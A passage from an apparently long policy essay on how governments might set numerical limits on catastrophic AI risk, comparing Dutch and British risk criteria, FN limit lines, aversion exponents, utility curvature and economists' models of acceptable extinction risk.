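E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year from an activity. The standard deviation, σ(N), measures how far the yearly toll tends to fall from that average. The committee proposed k = 3. For an accident that kills exactly N people with probability p, the standard deviation is N × √(p(1 − p)), which gives these scores:

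| System | Expected deaths | Standard deviation | Expected deaths + 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death, 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0995 | 0.31 |
| 100 deaths, 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 3.01 |

TU Delft misprints the first standard deviation as 0.0099, which is the variance, and omits the square on N from the variance formula.

The policy factor β sets the ceiling. It depends on how voluntary an activity is and who benefits, ranging from 100 for mountain climbing through 1 for driving to 0.01 for living near a factory. The advisers derived it from accident statistics, assuming that society has accepted the risks people already live with. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, comments that this basically treats what is as what ought to be, though he thinks it can help to identify outliers. There are no such statistics for AI catastrophes.

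The advisers called k the "risk aversion index", which is misleading. For rare accidents, the expected deaths hardly affect the score. In the 100-death system, the three standard deviations come to 300 times the expected deaths. The criterion then reduces to keeping k × N × √p below the ceiling, or, after squaring both sides,

p ≤ (100 × β / k)² / N²

An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times less likely, whether k is 3 or 6. Doubling k divides the permitted probability by four for accidents of every size, so k controls how strict the limit is overall. The weight stays at about 2 unless k is very close to zero, and an official who wanted a weight of 1.2 couldn't get it from this formula.

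The formula can also score a possible disaster as worse than a certain one. If 100 people are sure to die, the standard deviation is zero and the score is 100. If there is an even chance that all of them die or all survive, the score is 50 + 3 × 50 = 200. This doesn't happen with rare accidents, but it rules the formula out for harms that AI systems cause often.

Its best feature is that the standard deviation rises when failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 sites share a national ceiling with β = 0.03. If they fail independently, the national standard deviation is about 32 times that of one site (the square root of 1,000), and the criterion allows each site a probability of 0.001/N². If they all fail at once, the national standard deviation is 1,000 times that of one site, and the permitted probability drops to 0.000001/N², a thousand times lower. A regulator overseeing 1,000 organisations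 that run the same AI model would want a formula that distinguishes these cases.

### A limit line on a graph

The figure of 0.001/N² is also the Dutch limit line for chemical plants and similar sites. An FN curve shows how many accidents a year kill N people or more, and a limit line marks how high the curve may go:

yearly frequency of N or more deaths ≤ C / N^α

C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α is the slope. (Neither is related to the guardrail parameter of the same name.) Engineers call a line with α = 1 risk-neutral, because accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The Dutch line, with C = 0.001 and α = 2, allows a site one accident that kills ten or more people every 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more every 10 million years. The one-death system would exceed this line by a factor of 10, and the 100-death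 system by a factor of 1,000.

TU Delft derives the same line from the flood advisers' criterion, using 1,000 independent sites, k = 3 and a policy factor β of 0.03. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the β listed for a factory is 0.01, which would make the line nine times stricter.

A graph lets people see how a limit treats accidents of every size, which is probably why lines have been so popular. But a government that uses one can still be inconsistent. Jongejan points out that the Dutch line for industry reflected an aversion to large accidents, while the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences counted every death equally.

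The line was also never a strict prohibition. According to TU Delft, local authorities could let a site exceed it if they justified the decision, and they also had to justify accepting the risk from a site below it. Stibbe's *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act* explains that since January 2024 Dutch law has had no standard value for accidents that kill groups, though it still limits individual risk near hazardous sites to 1 in a million a year. The law designates "focus areas" around each site, where people indoors may need extra protection from fire, explosion or toxic gas. Authorities still have to consider the chance that ten or more people die, but NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet for the Dutch emergency services, says the new law no longer prescribes the calculated curve. At least one province, South Holland, planned to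 define a reference value in its own rules, according to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*. Anyone who cites the Dutch line as a precedent for AI should mention that the national government has stopped requiring it.

### Why the slope is not an aversion factor

A limit line with a slope of 2 is equivalent to an aversion factor with an exponent of 2 if a system can fail in only one way, since p ≤ C/N² is the same condition as p × N² ≤ C. But most systems can fail in many ways, and then the two can give different results. The aversion factor adds up the weighted harm from every possible failure, while the limit line applies to each point on the curve separately.

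Høj shows how much this matters with the line 0.01/N. A system with a single possible accident that just meets the line causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever the accident's size. A system whose curve touches the line at every number of deaths from 1 to 1,000 causes 0.075 expected deaths a year, 7.5 times as many, and also passes. So even a "risk-neutral" line can treat two systems with the same expected deaths differently.

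Jongejan gives a more general argument. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 100. A regulator with an exponent of 2 multiplies each accident's yearly chance by the square of its deaths. Each accident scores 1, and the regulator finds the total of 2 just acceptable. Engineers then rule out the larger accident. The regulator should now accept the ten-death accident at twice its old frequency, since that also scores 2. But a limit line drawn through the plant's original curve, which plots the yearly chance of at least a given number of deaths, would let that frequency rise by only 1%, from 0.01 to 0.0101. The line would be right only if the regulator thought 100 deaths no worse than ten.

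He also draws on work by Tim Bedford, who warned that even the exponent in a sum of weighted accidents shouldn't be read as risk aversion in the economist's sense. The exponent describes how bad a large accident is compared with a small one. Someone could use an exponent of 2 and still be indifferent between one 100-death accident for certain and an even chance of two such accidents or none. The exponent measures catastrophe aversion, which is needed to set a public limit, but a survey about gambling with money wouldn't reveal it.

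### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that limit lines are inconsistent. They reasoned that if two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should be just tolerable under the sum of their limits. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, work through a counterexample showing that limit lines can break this rule.

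Each system is allowed at most 1/N accidents a year with N or more deaths. The first system kills ten people once every ten years, and the second kills 100 people once every 100 years, so each is exactly at its limit. The limit for both together is 2/N. Together they cause 0.11 accidents a year with ten or more deaths, when the limit allows 0.2, and 0.01 accidents a year with 100 or more deaths, when the limit allows 0.02. The combined system therefore reaches at most 55% of its limit, although neither system has become safer.

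Merging can even bring two systems that each break their own limit into compliance. If each system had its accident 50% more often, each would break its own limit. Together they would cause 0.165 accidents a year with ten or more deaths and 0.015 with 100 or more, and both rates are within the combined limit. Two AI companies that each broke a limit line might likewise be able to comply by merging.

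Applying a limit separately to each part of a risk can also lead to approving the more dangerous option. Jongejan describes a Dutch risk limit for transporting hazardous materials that applied to each kilometre of a route. Suppose every kilometre of one 25-kilometre route just meets the limit, while a single kilometre of another 25-kilometre route carries five times the permitted risk and the rest carry almost none. The first route passes and the second fails, although the first is about five times as dangerous overall. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty in deciding whether a limit applies to each model, each company or each customer.

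Evans and Verlander would replace limit lines with a rule of minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. In the example, with harm measured in deaths, each system causes one expected death a year and the two together cause two, so judging them separately or together gives the same verdict.

The replies mostly accept the mathematics and defend the lines as practical tools. Jongejan concedes that the lines are hard to reconcile with expected utility, but thinks they can still roughly balance safety against other interests. He writes that a full cost-benefit analysis is slow and expensive, and that it is very hard to value what a huge accident does to a society. Expected disutility also relies on simplifications, such as assuming that people's reaction to a ten-death accident doesn't depend on how many smaller ones have happened that year. Høj, however, considers limit lines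 unsuited to modelling even a reasonable aversion to risk.

How much the inconsistency matters depends on what happens when a system exceeds the limit. If the company only has to explain itself, as in the old Dutch system, a wrong verdict wastes some time or means a chance to ask questions is missed. If the system is banned, a wrong verdict could keep a useful product off the market or let a dangerous one through. Jongejan suggests setting a national limit first, then dividing it according to what it costs to reduce the risk in each place. This would remove much of the incentive to merge or split, but the regulator would have to know those costs.

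### A curved utility function

The formulas so far treat harm separately from benefit. Economists often put both on one scale, using the same idea as the 2023 version of Circular A-4, that an extra dollar is worth less to richer people:

utility = c^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε)

Here c is income and ε (epsilon) sets how sharply the curve bends. OMB's main estimate of ε was 1.4. When ε = 0, the curve is a straight line and the rule is risk-neutral. The table shows how many times its face value each loss counts for, if a very small loss counts at face value.

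| Share of income lost | ε = 1.4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 13 | 100 |

The extra weight is negligible until a loss takes a large share of the total. In a country of 100 million people, 100 deaths are far too small a share for the curve to matter, so the formula rates the two Delft systems practically the same. An exponent, by contrast, gives 100 deaths the same factor whether they happen in Luxembourg or China.

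Because the curve also applies to gains, it can limit how much risk any benefit could justify. Suppose an AI system has an even chance of halving everyone's income and an even chance of raising it. At ε = 1.4, the gamble is worthwhile if the good outcome multiplies incomes by more than about 2.6. At ε = 2, no increase is large enough. Economists have used this kind of function to ask how much risk of extinction faster growth from AI could justify. They must also decide how bad extinction is, because otherwise losing everything counts as infinitely bad at any ε of 1 or more.

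In *Review of the J-value literature*, written for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Spackman (2009) doubted that such functions suit public decisions. He argued that they generally describe individuals or households, and that an institution normally has no good reason to depart from risk neutrality. Like Arrow and Lind's, his argument doesn't cover risks that rise and fall with the whole economy, and a catastrophe large enough for the curve to matter would almost certainly be such a risk. Jongejan similarly cautions that the risk-neutral Dutch flood calculations implicitly assume that everyone has full insurance at a fair price. Without such insurance, bearing a risk typically costs people more than the expected loss, and nobody sells insurance against the collapse of an economy.

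### A plain cap on probability

The simplest limit is a single risk threshold with no weight. For example, Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

A cap is easy to explain, and a company can check one estimate against one number. But its effect depends on how the regulator defines the event. A cap of 1 in 1,000 a year on fatal accidents would ban the system that risks one death and allow the one that risks 100, which is the opposite of what a catastrophe-averse regulator would want. Koessler and colleagues find that thresholds in other industries more often cover several levels of severity, each with its own probability.

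Leaving the weight out of the formula doesn't leave it out of the decision. Suppose the yearly benefit from AI depends on how much risk a government allows, as follows:

benefit in billions of dollars = 1,000 × √p

where p is the permitted yearly chance of catastrophe. More risk brings more benefit, but at a falling rate. A cap of 1 in 10,000 yields $10 billion a year. Loosening it by one chance in a million would add about $50 million. A government that turns down that $50 million to avoid a one-in-a-million chance is treating the catastrophe as if it cost at least a million times as much, or $50 trillion. If it would also refuse to tighten the cap, it values the catastrophe at about that figure.

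The implied cost of the event, in billions of dollars, is the slope of the benefit curve at the cap, which is 500/√p for a cap of p. A cap of 1 in a million implies a cost of $500 trillion, ten times the cost implied by a cap of 1 in 10,000. The stricter cap also reduces the benefit from $10 billion a year to $1 billion.

To turn the implied cost into a weight, the government needs to estimate the damage. If the catastrophe would kill a million people and officials value each life at $10 million, the damage is $10 trillion. The catastrophe then has a weight of 5 under the looser cap, which matches an exponent of about 1.12, and a weight of 50 under the stricter cap, which matches an exponent of about 1.28. If the damage were actually $100 trillion, then although 1 in 10,000 sounds cautious, the looser cap would be catastrophe accepting.

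The implied weight also changes when AI's benefits change, even if the cap stays the same. If AI became twice as useful at every level of risk, a cap of 1 in 10,000 would imply a cost of $100 trillion instead of $50 trillion. Nobody knows the benefit curve for AI, but a government could publish the implied cost under several plausible curves, and voters could judge whether the range looks reasonable.

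### British and Dutch practice compared

British regulators cap risk and also require operators to reduce it below the cap. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, divides risks into three regions. Operators must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, following established good practice is usually enough. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting any further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

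In Britain's nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The consultancy Risktec gives a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for workers.

HSE suggested that "grossly disproportionate" could mean a cost anywhere from just above the benefit, for low risks, to ten times the benefit, for risks close to intolerable. Suppose a safety valve would prevent 0.2 expected deaths over its lifetime. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death, the benefit is £330,000. An operator near the intolerable limit might have to spend up to £3.3 million on the valve. This multiplier rises with the level of risk but, unlike an aversion factor, doesn't depend directly on how many people would die at once.

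Britain had adopted only one numerical criterion for accidents that kill many people. Under HSE's 2001 policy document on risk, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. HSE extended this point into a line with a slope of 1, which sets the limit on the yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people at 0.01/N.

| Number of deaths | British boundary of the intolerable | Dutch industrial line |
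|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

HSE's inspectors also had software that could give extra weight to large accidents. After research questioned this weighting, HSE told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead, which is a weight of 1. It has since withdrawn that guidance. Even while the guidance applied, HSE's policy was not to force companies to reduce a risk that was a concern only because many people might die at once.

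For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the Dutch line looks a thousand times stricter than the British one. Yet Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, found that land use and levels of risk in the two countries ended up very similar. He warns that the same numerical criterion can mean different things in different legal and historical settings. The similar results probably arose because Dutch authorities could exceed their line if they gave reasons, while British operators had to keep reducing risks that were already well below theirs. A government that adopted either line for AI without the duties that accompany it could get a very different level of safety.

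### Which form suits which AI decision

A cap suits a decision to release a single AI model when the main worry is one catastrophe that people can describe, such as a biological weapon built with the model's help. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* advises companies to state the most risk they will accept for each kind of danger, ideally as a probability and a severity. A public cap could take the same form and be published with its implied cost.

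Where a model could cause accidents of very different sizes, the government could set a few caps and deliberately choose the gaps between them. With a weight of 1.2, a cap of 1 in 100,000 on accidents that kill about 100 people goes with a cap of about 1 in 25 million on accidents that kill about 10,000. The matching cap for a million deaths is about 1 in 6 billion. No test of an AI model could verify that, so the regulator would have to rely on required safeguards for accidents of that size. A few caps share the weakness of a limit line because each applies separately, so a system could reach all of them at once. With three caps, however, its total weighted harm can be at most three times that of a system that reaches only one.

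An aversion factor works better for comparing options, such as which diagnostic system a health service should buy or whether a safeguard is worth its price. Costs, benefits and weighted harms go into one sum, and nobody gains by merging or splitting the risks. A publicly chosen weight is also easiest to recognise in this form, so it makes sense for a government to adopt the weight as an exponent or a table of factors and derive any caps from it.

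A regulator watching a whole industry could publish an FN curve of the combined risk from all AI systems, and use a limit line to decide when to investigate. It should also report the standard deviation, because a rise while expected deaths stay the same may mean that more organisations have come to depend on the same few models.

The curved utility function is best for the rare decisions in which a large part of a country's future income is at stake, such as whether to allow AI systems that could automate most work but might also escape human control. A cap can't take account of gains that large, and an exponent applied to deaths leaves out the gains. The function requires an explicit figure for how bad extinction would be, and officials who use it should publish that figure as prominently as ε.

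## Testing how far the number changes the decision

Before asking anyone to choose a weight, officials should find out whether the choice would change the decision. If an AI system is worth approving at every weight that reasonable people defend, they don't need to agree on one. An analyst can check this with a sensitivity analysis, which evaluates the same decision at several weights. The analyst then finds and publishes the break-even weight, at which the better option changes.

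Option Y, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, was better than option X up to a weight of about 1.17. A committee that can't agree whether the weight should be 1.3 or 1.6 can still agree to reject Y. The break-even weight also depends on the accident's probability p:

break-even weight = log(5/p) / log(10,000)

If the chance is only 1 in 100,000, the break-even weight rises to about 1.42. If it is 1 in 1,000, the break-even weight is about 0.92, so even a risk-neutral official should reject Y. The analyst should therefore publish a break-even weight for each credible probability.

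Economists have run this kind of test on decisions about AI that might cause human extinction. They mostly vary the curvature of the utility function, which sets how quickly extra income loses value, rather than the weight given to deaths.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. He made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works:

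1. Each year of use raises consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services, by 10%. Normal US growth is about 2%.
2. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance of extinction.
3. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times their average yearly consumption of $40,000.
4. Another year of use is worthwhile if the growth exceeds the chance of extinction times the value of a year of life. At the start, 10% is more than 1% × 6, so society should go ahead.
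5. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Society should stop when it is worth ten, because 1% × 10 equals the 10% growth.

Curvature determines how soon that happens. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c) at a curvature of 1, 7c − 1 at a curvature of 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 at a curvature of 3. All three formulas give 6 today. Setting each equal to 10 gives the level of consumption at which to stop. Reaching that level takes ln(c)/0.1 years, and the total risk over that time is 1 − e^(−0.01 × years).

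| Curvature | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

At a curvature of 1, society should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. At a curvature of 2 or 3, it should stop within five years.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. The break-even yearly risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7%, at every curvature, so curvature doesn't change whether to start, though it greatly affects when to stop. If the only question were whether to start, there would be no reason to ask citizens to choose a curvature.

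### A single yes-or-no decision

Jones also considers an AI that might kill everyone at the moment of adoption. If it doesn't, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%. With his figures, his formula for the value of the future simplifies to

value = (6 + g / (r + (γ − 1) × g)) / r

where g is the growth rate and γ (gamma) is the curvature. The rate r sets how quickly the future loses importance. It is 2% a year, half from discounting and half from the yearly death rate. The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the value without AI divided by the value with it.

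At a curvature of 2, the part in the outer brackets is 6 + 0.02/0.04 = 6.5 without AI and 6 + 0.1/0.12 = 6.83 with it. Both are divided by r, which cancels in the ratio, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 6.5/6.83, or 4.9%.

| Curvature | Bracket without AI | Bracket with AI | Acceptable risk | If AI makes income infinite | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 6.99 | 10.76 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
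| 2 | 6.50 | 6.83 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 6.33 | 6.45 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Above a curvature of 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite income adds little, while longer lives add much more. Halving the death rate lowers r to 1.5%, and dividing by a smaller r raises the whole value at any curvature. At a curvature of 3, this raises the acceptable risk from 1.9% to 27%. Whether AI would halve the death rate is a question of fact, and at higher curvatures the answer matters more than whether the curvature is set at 2 or 3.

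We can also calculate the break-even curvature for a given risk. If AI does not lengthen lives, a 1% risk is acceptable at any curvature below about 4, and a 10% risk only below about 1.5. Few economists would defend a curvature above 4, so someone who accepts Jones's other figures and believes the risk is 0.5% doesn't need to settle on a curvature to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### Adding a weight for catastrophe

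Curvature is separate from the weight given to extinction. Jones notes that his models treat 10% of the population dying as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, which implies a weight of 1. He adds that many people would consider extinction worse, which could lower the acceptable risk.

Giving extra weight to deaths that occur in a single event could greatly lower the acceptable risk. With an exponent of 1.2 on the number of deaths, each of 8 billion deaths in one event counts as about 96 deaths. At a curvature of 2, the gain from AI is 0.33 and the loss from extinction is 96 × 6.5, so the acceptable risk falls from 4.9% to about 0.05%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 29% to about 0.4%.

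By comparison, raising the curvature from 1.01 to 3 lowers the acceptable risk from 35% to 1.9%, a factor of about 18. An analyst who tested only curvature would miss the more influential number. But someone who chose an exponent of 1.2 while thinking about accidents with 100 deaths may not have meant it to apply to 8 billion deaths, so officials should show people what their exponent implies at both sizes.

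### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the annual economic output per person of about $85,000.

His main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year. For comparison, the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

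Jones also gives a rough break-even test. Spending is worthwhile if this product is above 1:

effectiveness of spending × years × value of removing the risk

Effectiveness is 0.5, the period is ten years, and eliminating the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Multiplying these gives 3. If the risk were less than about a third as large, or the spending less than a third as effective, the product would fall below 1 and the best amount to spend would be nothing.

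Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, so anyone who quotes the average should also report how often the result was zero.

The value of a life and the effectiveness of spending affect the result most, and the figure for effectiveness is little more than a guess. Jones kept the curvature at 2 throughout, and it doesn't affect the break-even test. His main case leaves out future generations. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

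### A much lower acceptable risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider an AI that might kill everyone at once or make everyone much richer. In their preferred case, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and the curvature is 1.5. The acceptable risk of extinction is then 0.28% (one passage misprints it as 0.0028%). It rises to 45% at a curvature of 1 and falls to about 1 in 87,000 at a curvature of 2.

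Much of this effect of curvature, which looks even stronger than the one Jones found, comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption at a curvature of 1, 430 at 1.5 and 47,000 at 2. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the last figure is nearly $2 billion.

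Jones adjusts his formula so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption today. Using that value in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, while keeping curvature, growth and discounting the same, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. An official who compared only the two models' curvatures would misunderstand why their results differ.

The discount rate also affects the decision. In the preferred case, Growiec and Prettner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after AI took over, because a 3% discount rate gives everything after that date only 0.28% of the weight on all future time. People who think extinction in 200 years would be a terrible loss should object to the discount rate, because raising the curvature would only make the acceptable date later.

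### A much higher acceptable risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it raises their life expectancy if

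(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97% is acceptable. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The extra years account for most of this result. Discounting them at 3% a year would lower the 97% limit to about 44%. Bostrom also uses a curvature of 0.26 for length of life, taken from health economics research. That curvature by itself would lower the limit only to about 93%.

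Counting future people could change the answer in either direction. Suppose that for each person alive today, 1,000 future people would live for 80 years each, with or without AI. Counting their lives in full lowers the limit from 97% to 1.7%. But if AI also gave them 1,400 years each, the limit would be about 94%. Jones similarly found that when AI reduced the death rate, giving more weight to the future raised the acceptable risk to over 90%.

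These sums assume that the only alternative is never to build superintelligence, but people could also wait and build it more safely. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. If the risk is now 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if safety research cuts the risk to below about 7.8%. He usually finds that the best delay is a few years at most, and often favours a short pause after developers have built the system and can study it directly. These results depend on how fast safety research progresses, which is another question of fact.

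Results about pauses are also easy to get wrong. Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model was corrected in August 2025 because a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was best. A government that publishes a break-even value should also publish the code used to calculate it.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, several commenters objected that people alive today care about their children and humanity's future as well as their own lifespans. Bostrom replied that he regards his assumption as one part of ethics worth studying, not the whole of it. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means anyone who presents 97% to the public as the acceptable risk should say whose interests the figure leaves out.

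### When experts disagree about the probability

Experts' estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of a hundred. A weight of 1.2 multiplies the harm from 100 deaths by only 2.5, so for an accident of that size, the dispute about probability matters far more than the choice of weight. The same weight multiplies the harm from 8 billion deaths by 96, so for extinction the two matter about equally.

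An analyst can compare the range of experts' risk estimates with the range of acceptable risks. In Jones's yes-or-no model without longer lives, the acceptable risk rises from 1.9% to 35% as the curvature falls from 3 to about 1. If experts put the risk between 0.01% and 1%, AI's risk is acceptable at every curvature in this range. If they put it between 0.1% and 10%, the decision depends on which estimate and which curvature the analyst uses.

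In the second case, gathering evidence may be more useful than continuing to debate the number. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator who can allow an AI system immediately or first require a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, the regulator decides whether to allow a wider release. In their model, this gives the best result for society even if developers are too optimistic and the regulator can't tell what they believe. But a trial is useful only if people can still withdraw the system afterwards. Limiting the number of users wouldn't make it safe to test a system that might escape human control.

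### When the largest losses dominate

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that possible catastrophes can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. We have hardly any data about extreme outcomes, so an analyst has to treat them as more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, because the probabilities fall slowly as the losses grow. If they fall slowly enough, the expected loss is infinite, and society should apparently pay almost anything to reduce the risk slightly.

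Even with an upper limit, the largest losses can dominate the total harm. Suppose the yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people is 0.001/N, up to 10 billion deaths. At a weight of 1, accidents that kill between one and ten people contribute as much to the total as accidents that kill between 1 billion and 10 billion. At a weight of 1.2, accidents that kill more than 10 million people contribute about three-quarters of the total. No technological accident has ever killed that many people, so at that weight most of the total comes from the range of accident sizes with the least evidence.

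William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions, such as a utility function in which losing everything is infinitely bad. People accept small risks of death whenever they drive, so they evidently don't regard their own deaths as infinitely bad. Jones avoids the problem by giving death a fixed value.

Weitzman accepted that a cap on the loss makes the answer finite, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the cap. Comparing Jones with Growiec and Prettner supports him. Lowering the value of a year of life from 430 years of consumption to six raised the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 16%. Officials should therefore find a break-even value for the cap as well as for the weight.

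### Guarding against the worst case

An official who distrusts all the probabilities might ignore them and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule called maximin. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, objects that eliminating the worst case for AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In a pandemic, the same rule might keep everyone at home indefinitely. Precautions can also create new risks with unknown probabilities.

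Sunstein thinks the common objection that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion misses the point when people have no probabilities to work with. He would consider using maximin where the worst case is much worse than the alternatives and avoiding it means giving up little. In one of his examples, a new technology might bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would rule it out, but a country that could easily afford the loss might sensibly take the chance without knowing the odds.

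He also thinks complete ignorance is rare, because officials can often give at least a range. If a technology costs $500 million and its benefits lie between $600 million and $500 billion, the benefits exceed the cost wherever they fall in that range. If its costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, break-even analysis can't show whether the benefits justify the costs.

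Sunstein suggests that officials might be able to put the risk of a catastrophe between 1% and 5%. If that were the risk of extinction in the version of Jones's yes-or-no model that leaves out longer lives, AI would pass across the whole range at a curvature of 1.01 and across nearly all of it at 2. At 3, it would pass only if the risk were below 1.9%. With an exponent of 1.2 on deaths, it would fail at every risk in the range at all three curvatures. For a decision like this one, it would be worth asking the public how much weight to give deaths.

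## Asking the public through surveys and choice experiments

Researchers can estimate the weight the public gives to catastrophes without bringing people together to discuss it. They can infer it from the risks people already run, ask what people would pay to avoid an accident, or have people choose between accidents of different sizes. Choices between accidents measure catastrophe aversion most directly, and most researchers who have used this method found none.

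### Risks people already run

In a 1969 article in *Science*, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer people's attitudes to risk from their behaviour. He compared the death rates of activities such as driving, hunting and flying with their benefits, assuming that society had reached an acceptable balance between the two over time. People seemed to tolerate about 1,000 times more risk in activities they chose than in ones that others imposed on them. This matters for how strict a limit should be when an AI company exposes outsiders to danger, but it doesn't show how much weight to give large accidents.

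According to Rheinberger and Treich, nuclear engineers used similar reasoning to try to infer a risk-aversion weight, arguing that the relationship between the size and frequency of accidents reflected society's attitude to risk. For example, if accidents that kill 100 people happened a hundredth as often as accidents that kill ten, society would appear to be using a weight of 2. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public "appears to accept more readily" the harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones.

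But large accidents may be rare for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. Few vehicles carry 100 people, and a chemical plant usually kills that many only when several things fail at once. And people often don't know what risks they run, or can't afford a safer option. AI has no long record of accepted risks to study, and a company that released a dangerous model could cite the lack of protest as proof of consent.

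### What people would pay

If people are averse to catastrophes, they should tell researchers that they would pay more per expected death to prevent larger accidents. If they would pay $6 million per expected death to prevent accidents that kill one person, and $15 million per expected death to prevent accidents that kill 100, each death in the larger accident counts 2.5 times as much, which matches an exponent of 1.2.

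In *A mixed logit approach to study preferences for safety on Alpine roads*, Rheinberger (2011) estimated that people would pay the equivalent of 6.0 to 7.8 million Swiss francs per life saved. The type of hazard made no significant difference, and he found no sign that people would pay extra out of dread of natural hazards. This is only indirect evidence about the risk-aversion parameter, because a hazard can be frightening without killing many people at once.

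Some writers have simply picked a premium for catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich describe how Richard Posner valued each of 12 billion lives at $28 million, deliberately inflating the figure to reflect the horror of human extinction. That is 3.5 times the $8 million the Environmental Protection Agency was using, but for 12 billion deaths it is equivalent to raising the number of deaths to a power of only about 1.05.

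People may pay less to avoid a risk if others share it. In *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, Manghi and Di Cagno (2026) gave 91 participants, mostly students in Rome, €20 each and a 5% chance of losing it. In one version, a separate random draw decided whether each participant lost the money, while in the other a single draw decided for everyone in the session. Participants named the most they would pay to remove their own risk. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters drew a random price and charged it only to people who had offered more. The average offer was €2.21 for the separate risk and €1.92 for the shared one.

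An offer protected only the person who made it, so nobody could save money by relying on others to pay. The 13% drop therefore suggests that people mind a loss slightly less when everyone around them suffers it too, which is a mild form of catastrophe acceptance. But €20 is a small stake, and people could feel very differently about sharing a disaster that kills their families. Manghi and Di Cagno also asked participants to imagine having €100,000. On average, participants said they would pay about €54,000 to be safe from fatal illness and €42,000 to be safe from nuclear war. This comparison is less useful because the two dangers differ in probability and in many other ways.

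Manghi and Di Cagno suggest that governments could win support for preparedness by presenting shared threats as personal ones. A government trying to measure the public's weight shouldn't do this, because the framing would change the result.

### Choosing between accidents

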